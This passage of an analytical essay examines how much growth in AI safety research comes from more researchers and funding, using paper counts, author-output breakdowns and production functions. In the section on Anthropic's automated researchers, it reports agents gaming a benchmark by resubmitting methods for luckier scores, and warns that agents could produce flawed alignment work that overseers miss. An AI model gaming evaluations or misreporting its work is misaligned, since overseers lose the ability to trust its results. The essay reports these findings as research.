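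Growth differed widely by topic. Papers on attacking, defending and constraining models, a group that includes alignment training, rose from about 6 in 2020 to about 770 in 2025. Papers on interpretability and related work rose from 19 to about 420, and those on agent foundations from about 6 to about 8. The percentages for 2020 are unstable because they are based on only 34 papers, but differences this large are unlikely to result from how the papers were classified.

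### Why other counts reach tens of thousands

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. Silva and Oduro found only 320 safety papers from 2020 to 2023.

One reason is that ETO searches English-language AI articles in a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles, while Silva and Oduro use ten selective conferences. Their definitions also differ. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research focused on making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects in real use. That covers robustness, explanation and bias in any kind of AI system, so a paper on fixing a biased credit-scoring program could count.

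ETO's method adds its own uncertainty. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO developed simple rules that predicted those labels, mostly from keywords. ETO kept the rules whose positive predictions were right at least 74% of the time, used them to label a larger set, and trained a classifier on the result. Some rules may have used the year of publication. If they treated recent articles as more likely to concern safety, the method produced part of the measured growth.

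ETO's count grew by 312% from 2018 to 2023, or 33% a year. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, found almost the same rate for 2017 to 2022. AI research overall more than doubled in that earlier period, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, and safety stayed at about 2% of it in both editions. In Silva and Oduro's narrower count, safety papers grew about twice as fast even before 2024. Researchers changing topics could explain part of the difference. Someone who moves from protecting image classifiers to protecting chatbots adds to the narrow count but not to ETO's, which already included their earlier work.

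Figures from newer editions of ETO's data cannot simply be added to its older series. *Still a drop in the bucket* counted 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, of which about 30%, or roughly 13,500, had authors at American organisations. ETO's *AI safety* gives 11,829 such articles for 2019 to 2024. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total, since American output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024. The drop probably comes from changes to the database, because ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations and a new classification of research fields.

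Which papers count as safety research depends on the definition used, even when the conferences are nearly the same. Silva and Oduro compared their first-stage labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who started from keyword lists. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27% as safety. It put 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning, often because a word such as "conservative" had a technical meaning unrelated to AI safety.

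Conversely, only about 680 of the 3,172 papers that Silva and Oduro kept as safety papers in the first stage appear in the matched set. This is partly because Roytburg and Miller didn't have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, but their keywords probably also missed many papers.

| | Period | Publications covered | Safety papers | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | Ten conferences | 2,182 | 107% |
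| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2020–2025 | Three conferences | 1,320 | 96% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Twelve conferences, two without 2025 | 2,874 | Not stated |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | English-language AI articles | About 45,000 | 33% |

All the counts with a growth rate show safety research growing quickly, by 33% to 107% a year. The rate depends mainly on the definition and the period, so no single figure describes the growth of research output.

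### Who writes the papers

Most of the growth in safety papers comes from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the papers for connections to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Between 2019 and 2026, safety papers with a connection rose from 5 to 150, while those without one rose from 4 to 804. The search missed an estimated 10% of organisational affiliations, far too few to change this result. Headcounts by organisation, such as McAleese's 604, therefore probably leave out most of the people who write safety papers for these conferences.

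Specialist organisations also contribute to research that others lead. Google DeepMind led 42 of the papers but had at least one author on 107. OpenAI had authors on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of the total. No other philanthropic funder appears in more than 10.

Roytburg and Miller come closest to a count of safety authors. They found 1,233 people who wrote two or more papers, all on safety. This undercounts regular safety authors because they scored each author on the safety and ethics keywords in that person's papers, and a single ethics keyword was enough to make an author "mixed". About half of all authors with two or more papers, 2,328 people, were mixed. Adding all of them to the 1,233 gives 3,561, which is too high because some worked mainly on ethics.

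The same study found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within the same group. Some of this follows from the method, because coauthors all get their shared paper's keywords. But the finding fits other evidence that safety didn't grow by drawing people away from AI ethics. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, from 318 to 1,213.

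Measuring output per author over time would require the number of safety authors in each year, which none of these studies gives.

### Papers as authors times average output

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses yearly author counts for computer science as a whole to separate growth in the number of authors from growth in output per author. It covers papers from 2010 to 2025, mainly on the preprint site arXiv.

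They divided each paper equally among its authors. Someone who wrote one paper alone and another with three colleagues gets credit for 1.25 papers. The credits for each paper add up to one, so the credits of all authors add up to the number of papers. If P is the number of papers in a year, A the number of people who published at least one, and Q their average credit, then:

P = A × Q

Growth between two periods splits exactly into two parts when written in logarithms:

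ln(P₂ / P₁) = ln(A₂ / A₁) + ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

The authors' share of growth is the first term on the right divided by the term on the left. It exceeds 100% when average output falls. For example, if 10 authors write 10 papers in one year and 50 authors write 40 papers some years later, average output falls from 1 paper per author to 0.8.

| | Early | Late | Late / early | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
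| Authors | 10 | 50 | 5 | ln 5 / ln 4 = 116% |
| Papers per author | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | ln 0.8 / ln 4 = −16% |
| Papers | 10 | 40 | 4 | 100% |

The 50 authors wrote 40 papers. They would have written 50 if output per author had not fallen. The growth in papers therefore came entirely from the increase in authors, and the fall in output per author offset part of that increase's effect.

For AI, which Li and colleagues define as eight arXiv categories including machine learning, computer vision and robotics, the authors' share was 102.7% between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. The average author appeared on 70% more papers a year, but the number of authors per paper grew by 87%, so average credit per author fell by about 10%.

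The result doesn't depend much on how credit is divided. If the first author gets all of it, the authors' share is 97.4%. The result also isn't limited to preprints. Submissions to ICLR grew 23.9-fold from 2017 to 2025 and the number of people submitting grew 25-fold, which gives an authors' share of 101.4%.

From 2022 to 2025, when language models became common writing aids, growth in the number of authors still accounted for 98.9% of the growth in computer science papers. Growth in the number of first authors accounted for 91.1%, so papers per first author rose modestly.

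The average is nearly constant despite large changes among individuals. The next table shows arXiv computer science authors in 2021 and 2025, with their average credit in papers.

| | Authors | Average in 2021 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| Published before 2021 and returned by 2025 | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |
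| Published in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |
| **All authors of 2021** | **155,620** | **0.50** | |
| **All authors of 2025** | **308,583** | | **0.49** |

People who published in both years raised their average by 41%, but their share of all authors fell from 44% to 22%. The newcomers who outnumbered them averaged only a third as much, so the overall average fell by 1%.

The 41% leaves out everyone who had stopped publishing on arXiv by 2025, so it doesn't measure a typical researcher's gain. The 155,620 people who published in 2021 together produced about 77,500 papers that year and about 67,300 in 2025, a fall of 13%. Some of those who continued were probably students in 2021 and would have published more four years later in any period. The gains were also uneven. Among those who were in the top 5% of first authors in 2018 to 2020 and published in both 2021 and 2025, the average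 rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two papers a year.

"New" means new to computer science on arXiv, and about three quarters of the authors counted as new between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Part of the increase therefore comes from researchers increasingly posting preprints. From 2010 to 2023, computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold, while journal and conference papers in the bibliography DBLP only doubled. Even in DBLP, the number of authors grew faster than the number of papers.

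The split is arithmetic and does not identify causes. Suppose a student who would otherwise have published nothing that year finishes a paper with the help of an AI tool. The tool has made the student more productive, but the formula records one more author because it only counts people with a paper. An authors' share near 100% is therefore compatible with real gains from AI tools. Li and colleagues also don't separate safety from other AI research, so their result covers AI research as a whole and doesn't measure alignment researchers directly.

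### What paper counts miss

A paper count gives a minor benchmark the same weight as a major discovery. Citations are a rough measure of influence. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. But citations also depend on how fashionable a topic is, and ETO defines safety so broadly that its average reveals little about alignment. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes contradicted each other.

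Conference counts also leave out work published elsewhere, which can make some topics look almost unstudied. Silva and Oduro found only two papers on AI control, which studies how to prevent harm from a system that may be working against its operators. The three-conference count included nine, out of 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026.

Work missing from the count distorts measured growth only if the missing share changes. Suppose researchers complete 100 pieces of safety work in one year and publish 20 at conferences, then complete 200 some years later and publish 100. Conference papers have grown fivefold, but research has doubled. This could have happened as safety became a more accepted topic at conferences. Unpublished work inside companies, such as DeepMind's on mitigations, makes the count understate growth if that work is growing.

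Researchers can also start describing their existing work, such as making models reliable, as AI safety, perhaps because the term now attracts funding or attention. Silva and Oduro limited the effect of this relabelling by putting general reliability research in a separate class. But the model they used was given only titles and abstracts, so it couldn't always distinguish a change in the research from a change in its description. Nobody has measured how many of the new papers are relabelled, although the proportion that passed the second stage rose, as one would expect if relabelling had become more common.

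Relabelling existing work as safety research is most misleading when the papers and the people come from different counts. Suppose 100 researchers at safety organisations write 100 papers a year, and 50 university researchers begin to call their own 50 papers safety research. Dividing the 150 papers by the 100 people at safety organisations gives 1.5 papers each, up from 1.0, although nobody is writing more. Including the 50 university researchers in the headcount would keep the average at 1.0.

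## How much of the speed-up more people and money explain

Safety papers at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied rose about eightfold from 2023 to 2025, from 160 to 1,282. McAleese's counts of technical researchers grew much more slowly, from 277 in 2022 to 604 in 2025. If they grew at a steady rate, there were about 359 researchers in 2023, which means about a 1.7-fold rise by 2025. Taking logarithms splits the growth in papers into a part due to more researchers and a part due to more papers per researcher.

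| | 2023 | 2025 | Growth factor | Logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 160 | 1,282 | 8.0 | 2.08 | 100% |
| Counted researchers | 359 | 604 | 1.7 | 0.52 | 25% |
| Papers per counted researcher | 0.45 | 2.12 | 4.8 | 1.56 | 75% |

On this calculation, more people explain a quarter of the growth from 2023 to 2025. Starting in 2022 gives 28%, and starting in 2024 gives 33%. To account for the rest, each researcher would have to have published nearly five times as many papers in 2025 as in 2023. Working methods probably didn't improve that much in two years. More likely, the headcount leaves out many of the people who wrote the papers.

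### Why the simple sum misleads

The conferences nearly doubled in size over the same two years, so if safety had kept its 2023 share of accepted papers, it would have had about 300 papers in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for 30% of the growth in safety papers. The 30% cannot be added to the 25% explained by a larger workforce, since the conferences grew partly because more researchers submitted papers.

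The headcount leaves out many people who write safety papers. According to Li and colleagues, the average computer science paper on arXiv had 4.75 authors in recent years. At that rate, the 1,282 safety papers of 2025 had about 6,100 authors, counting people once for each paper they worked on. The average computer science author appeared on 2.36 arXiv papers a year. Even if safety authors matched that rate and wrote about nothing else, there would be about 2,600 of them, more than four times the 604 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

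These uncounted authors could explain the whole fivefold rise. Suppose 100 people outside the count worked on safety in 2023. For papers per person to stay constant, that number would have to reach about 3,100 in 2025. This is within the range that the author lists suggest, although most of these people would be students and academics who spend only part of their time on safety.

The result also depends on what counts as a safety paper. Using a broader definition, ETO found that the number of papers grew 33% a year from 2018 to 2023. If papers had grown at that rate, the same 30% annual growth in researchers would explain 91% of the increase. This simple calculation therefore gives a share anywhere from a quarter to nine tenths, depending on which papers and researchers are counted.

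### Researchers, duplication and progress

Progress need not rise in proportion to the number of researchers even if the headcount is right. Two teams that spend a year on the same defence against jailbreaks may achieve little more than one team would. Economists allow for this with a production function, a formula that relates what a field achieves to what goes into it:

progress = k × R^λ × q

R is the number of researchers, q is output per researcher after allowing for duplicated work, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but increases it by 41% if λ is 0.5, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41.

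When λ is below 1, progress per researcher falls as the field grows, even if everyone works as well as before. At λ = 0.5, doubling the field cuts progress per researcher by 29%. If it stayed constant while the field grew, that would be a sign that researchers had become more productive.

McAleese's two counts imply that the field had 2.2 times as many researchers in 2025 as in 2022. Nobody has measured how much faster alignment research progressed over those years, but people who believe it sped up might claim that the pace doubled or tripled. The table shows how much q would have to change to make each claim true.

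| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of 2.2 times the researchers | 1.48 | 1.81 | 2.20 |
| Change in q if progress doubled | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Change in q if progress tripled | 2.02 | 1.66 | 1.36 |

At λ = 1, the extra researchers more than explain a doubling of progress, and q would have fallen by 9%. At λ = 0.5, a tripling would require q to double. The uncertainty in the headcount matters almost as much as λ. The plausible range for headcount growth in this period is 18% to 34% a year, which multiplies the workforce by 1.6 to 2.4 over three years. If progress doubled and λ = 0.75, q would have risen by 38% at the low end of that range and by 4% at the high end.

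Money shouldn't be counted separately from people in this formula, because much of it pays their salaries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) avoids this double counting by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers that all the spending, including what went to equipment, could have hired. If a field's spending triples from $60 million to $180 million while the cost of a researcher rises from $300,000 to $450,000, its effective workforce only doubles, from 200 to 400. Some of the recent growth in safety funding has probably gone to higher pay rather than more research effort, because non-profits have had to compete with the pay at AI companies.

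### What economists know about λ

λ has no agreed value. Bloom and colleagues used 1 as their main assumption and checked their results with 0.75. They cite one economist who allowed for a value above 1, because researchers can learn from each other. Another economist they cite showed that duplication can occur even when λ is 1. Published estimates varied so much that the size of the effect was hard to judge, so Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled them statistically in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*.

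A value below 1 seems more suitable for alignment than it was for Bloom and colleagues. Their measure of effort already gives less weight to less skilled researchers, because they earn less. Weighted by pay, a researcher earning $300,000 and a trainee earning $100,000 count as 1.33 experienced researchers, while a headcount counts them as two. Bloom and colleagues also expected duplication and a shortage of talent to matter more when research expands suddenly rather than slowly. A field that more than doubles in three years, largely by adding newcomers, is closer to the sudden case.

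Research can also slow down because the remaining problems are harder, which lowers q. Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. At λ = 1, productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. At λ = 0.75, by the same arithmetic, it fell about ninefold, so duplication explains only part of the decline.

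If productivity in alignment fell at the same 6.8% a year as in chip-making, it would drop by nearly a fifth in three years, and 2.2 times the researchers would make only about 1.8 times the progress at λ = 1. But chip-making was already an industry in 1971, and in a young field better tools may make problems easier more quickly than researchers use up the easy ones.

Bloom and colleagues warn that their results would be misleading if they had missed more of the research in early years than in later ones. To avoid this, they included firms that few people remember. Intel is the obvious company to count, but it did only 0.4% of the chip research they found for 1971. Early counts of safety researchers have the same weakness, and nobody has searched as thoroughly for the people left out.

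Their conclusion also depends on counting each doubling of transistors as the same amount of progress, however many transistors it adds. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark. Chips gained roughly three million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971 with 18 times the research effort, so each researcher added over 160,000 times as many. Productivity therefore fell sharply if progress is measured in doublings, but rose enormously if it is measured in transistors added. Alignment has no agreed quantity to measure in either way.

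### McAleese's argument from Lotka's law

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese argued that a field's output rises in proportion to its number of researchers, which amounts to λ = 1. He relied on Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly researchers publish:

Y = C / X^n

Lotka's law estimates the number of people who have published X articles as C/Xⁿ, where C is the number who have published exactly one and n sets how quickly the numbers fall as X rises. In one analysis of six months of Alignment Forum posts, C was about 80 and n about 2.3. Doubling C in the formula also doubled total posts.

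They had to double, because the total is C multiplied by a sum that depends only on n:

total articles = C × (1 + 2/2^n + 3/3^n + …)

Doubling C while n stays the same doubles the total, whatever the data are. McAleese assumed that a larger field would have the same mix of frequent and occasional authors, and data from one period can't test this. If newcomers write less, n rises. For example, if C doubles and n rises from 2.3 to 2.6, the number of authors with up to ten posts rises by about 85% and the number of posts they write rises by about 64%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8.

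A proper test compares the same field at two sizes, as Li and colleagues did for computer science. The number of papers rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of authors, as McAleese expected. But the mix of authors changed a great deal. From 2021 to 2025, the variance in first-author papers per person grew ten times as fast as the average. Established authors wrote more and many newcomers wrote little, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

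The balance could differ in a field with too few supervisors for its newcomers. People who published their first computer science paper with an experienced co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish another within three years than those whose co-authors were all new too. Supervision may not explain the whole gap, because more able or better-connected newcomers may find experienced co-authors more easily. But if supervision explains part of the gap, adding trainees faster than senior researchers lowers λ.

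McAleese cautioned that more posts would not necessarily mean faster progress. He thought more researchers would help if they could divide large problems into parts and work on them separately. A comment on his 2025 count contrasted the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people, with the law of gravitation, which took one. Testing models for many kinds of bad behaviour is fairly easy to divide, but developing a theory of how to keep a much more capable system under control may be harder to split up. A larger field is still more likely to include someone who can develop such a theory.

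Two teams that reach the same result can both publish it, so λ may be close to 1 for papers and well below 1 for progress. Evidence that the number of papers grows as fast as the number of researchers therefore doesn't show that progress grows as fast.

### Models to experiment on, computing and delays

In 2022 McAleese predicted that safety research would get easier as AI systems came to resemble the advanced ones researchers worried about. Before large language models, researchers who worried that an AI system might deceive its developers had to argue from theory or toy examples. Now they can download a model and test it for deception the same afternoon.

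The published papers fit this explanation. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, 38% analysed models' internals and 21% used attacks. The number of papers on attacking, defending and constraining models also grew greatly after 2020, while the number on agent foundations, which needs no models, hardly increased. If the growth had come only from having more researchers, both topics should have grown.

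Money and fashion could have produced the same pattern. Open Philanthropy judged most work on agent foundations below its standard for funding, and students tend to choose topics that lead to publications and jobs. New models also create new problems to study, such as chatbot jailbreaks, and a paper on a new problem doesn't mean that researchers are closer to solving the old ones.

Computing power is an input that headcounts leave out. If C now stands for computing, the formula becomes:

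progress = k × R^a × C^b × q

Suppose, using invented exponents, that a is 0.7 for researchers and b is 0.3 for computing, and that the field has 2.2 times the researchers and ten times the computing. The extra people multiply progress by 1.7 and the extra computing by 2.0, or about 3.5 together. Someone who counted only people would wrongly attribute the doubling from computing to better researchers. Nobody publishes how much computing safety researchers use. Much academic work needs little of it, so computing probably explains less of the growth in conference papers than of the work inside AI companies. The largest recent awards of computing came in 2026, too late to affect papers accepted by 2025.

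Grants also take time to produce results. A grant made in 2022 might pay for a student who starts in 2023, runs experiments in 2024 and presents the results in 2025. Open Philanthropy's technical grants peaked in 2022 and safety papers grew fastest in 2024, which would fit a delay of about two years. But only about 5% of the safety papers at the three largest conferences acknowledged Open Philanthropy, so its grants can't have paid directly for most of the increase.

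The delay before new researchers or funding lead to published papers matters less for people than for money. If the workforce grows by a steady 30% a year, it grows 1.7-fold over any two years, so comparing the papers of 2023 and 2025 with the researchers of 2022 and 2024 makes no difference. Funding is irregular, so shifting it by a year can change the result completely. Any effect of the very large 2026 grants on published papers should appear mostly from 2027.

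### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI systems now do some alignment research themselves. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

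For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result to a shared forum before trying again. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions, and another copy of Claude checked their code before each run.

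The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

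According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations on almost every problem.

Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long at about $4 an hour each costs roughly $130, while eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at the rate the study paid. Neither figure includes the cost of graphics processors or of building the benchmarks.

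Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would appear about 13 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the 28 people may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

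The agents' apparent lead over humans also depends on how results are averaged. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But it also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. If so, the best human idea closed roughly two thirds of the gap on its first attempt.

Chen and colleagues also gave 30 runs a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as 30 runs without one. The agents still depended on earlier human research. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98% built on one published technique. They closed 21% of the gap without the literature survey, compared with 29% with it, and 17% without the shared forum, compared with 23% with it. Each of these conditions was run only once, so the differences could be chance. But the forum result suggests that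 the agents benefited from each other's results, and the sycophancy figure shows how similar their ideas could be. Both effects help determine λ for AI labour, as they do for people.

The agents also improved a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, using about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. But normal training has to cover much more than ten problems, and the agent had optimised its method against the same kind of test used to measure the 65%.

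### AI labour in the accounts

These results cannot explain why safety papers multiplied between 2023 and 2025, because the models that produced the results came later. Earlier tools may have helped people write and code faster, but that is a much smaller change than having an agent run the whole experiment.

For later years, how much of the speed-up headcount explains depends partly on whether AI agents count as workers. Suppose 100 researchers use agents that do as much work as another 50 people. Counting the agents as workers gives a 50% rise in input and no change in productivity, while counting only humans gives a 50% rise in output per researcher. Either choice is reasonable, but switching between them would create or remove an apparent rise in productivity. Counting money avoids part of the problem, because spending includes the cost of running the agents.

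However fast agents are, the work left to humans limits how much they can speed up research. If agents made 30% of a researcher's work ten times faster and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.4 times as fast. With 2.2 times the researchers and λ = 1, that would be just enough to explain a tripling of progress. Nobody has measured what share of alignment work agents can speed up this much. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks, where an agent gets a result within an hour or so. They expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an AI system works for days, because each test takes much longer.

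The benchmarks also protect against mistakes that would be hard to detect elsewhere. Chen and colleagues classed 39 of the agents' 1,601 submitted methods as cheating, mostly for resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about research that nobody can easily check, where they argue agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that both humans and other agents miss, even if no agent attempts sabotage. Developers would then believe a system was aligned when it wasn't, and anyone measuring research output would count the flawed work as progress.

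### Papers are not progress

The number of papers is a poor measure of progress. In a few weeks of computing, the agents in this study wrote more short papers than Silva and Oduro counted safety papers at ten conferences in all of 2025. Each of the agents' papers had an abstract, references and a description of the method, but the study contributed only a handful of useful methods and evidence about what agents can do.

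Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted were mainly about AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Many people entered the field because of such dangers. The count misses much of this work, because some of it appears on websites or stays inside companies. But since so few of the papers cover these problems, the eightfold growth in conference papers is very weak evidence about progress on them.

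Silva and Oduro have a different objection to the field's priorities. They think that by testing models mainly against benchmarks, the field overlooks the people AI already harms, especially Black communities. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and fewer than 1% draw on evidence from deployed systems. Someone who agrees with this objection and someone mainly concerned about extinction could accept the same paper counts but disagree about whether the field had made any progress.

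Benchmarks come closer to measuring progress because they record whether a model behaves better. But a benchmark covers only the failures its designers thought of, and a high score may not last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Better scores on ten known problems show real progress on those problems, but they are weak evidence about systems more capable than the people who test them.

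### The case for inputs and the case against

Computer science as a whole offers some support for the view that inputs explain nearly all of the speed-up. From 2022 to 2025, growth in the number of authors explained 91% to 99% of the growth in papers, depending on how Li and colleagues divided the credit between author numbers and output per author. If the lower figure also held for safety papers from 2023 to 2025, the number of authors would have grown about 6.7-fold and output per author by only 20%. The long author lists make this plausible. A 2.2-fold increase in researchers is enough to explain a doubling in the pace of progress if λ is at least 0.88, before counting any extra computing.

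Those who think more people and money don't explain the whole speed-up can point out that authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%, even though the average across all authors stayed flat. Experiments on language models are also cheaper and faster than anything available to alignment researchers in 2020. The field expanded quickly, which probably made progress grow less than proportionally with research input (λ below 1). If progress has at least doubled despite the duplication and inexperience that came with this growth, researchers must have become more effective.

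The two sides could disagree even if they accepted the same numbers. Suppose the 277 researchers of 2022 all stayed and raised their output by 41%, and the 327 people who joined by 2025 each produced a third as much as an established researcher did by then. Total output would almost double while the workforce grew 2.2-fold. By the logarithmic split, more people would explain 115% of the growth, because average output per person would fall. Yet 43% of the extra output would come from established researchers producing more.

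The case that more people and money explain the speed-up is stronger for papers, because the headcount leaves out thousands of authors and no known tool could have raised output per person fivefold by 2025. How much they explain of the speed-up in progress depends on λ and on how much faster the field has actually moved, and nobody has measured either. It would help to follow the same alignment researchers over several years, as long as the comparison accounted for people publishing more as their careers advance.
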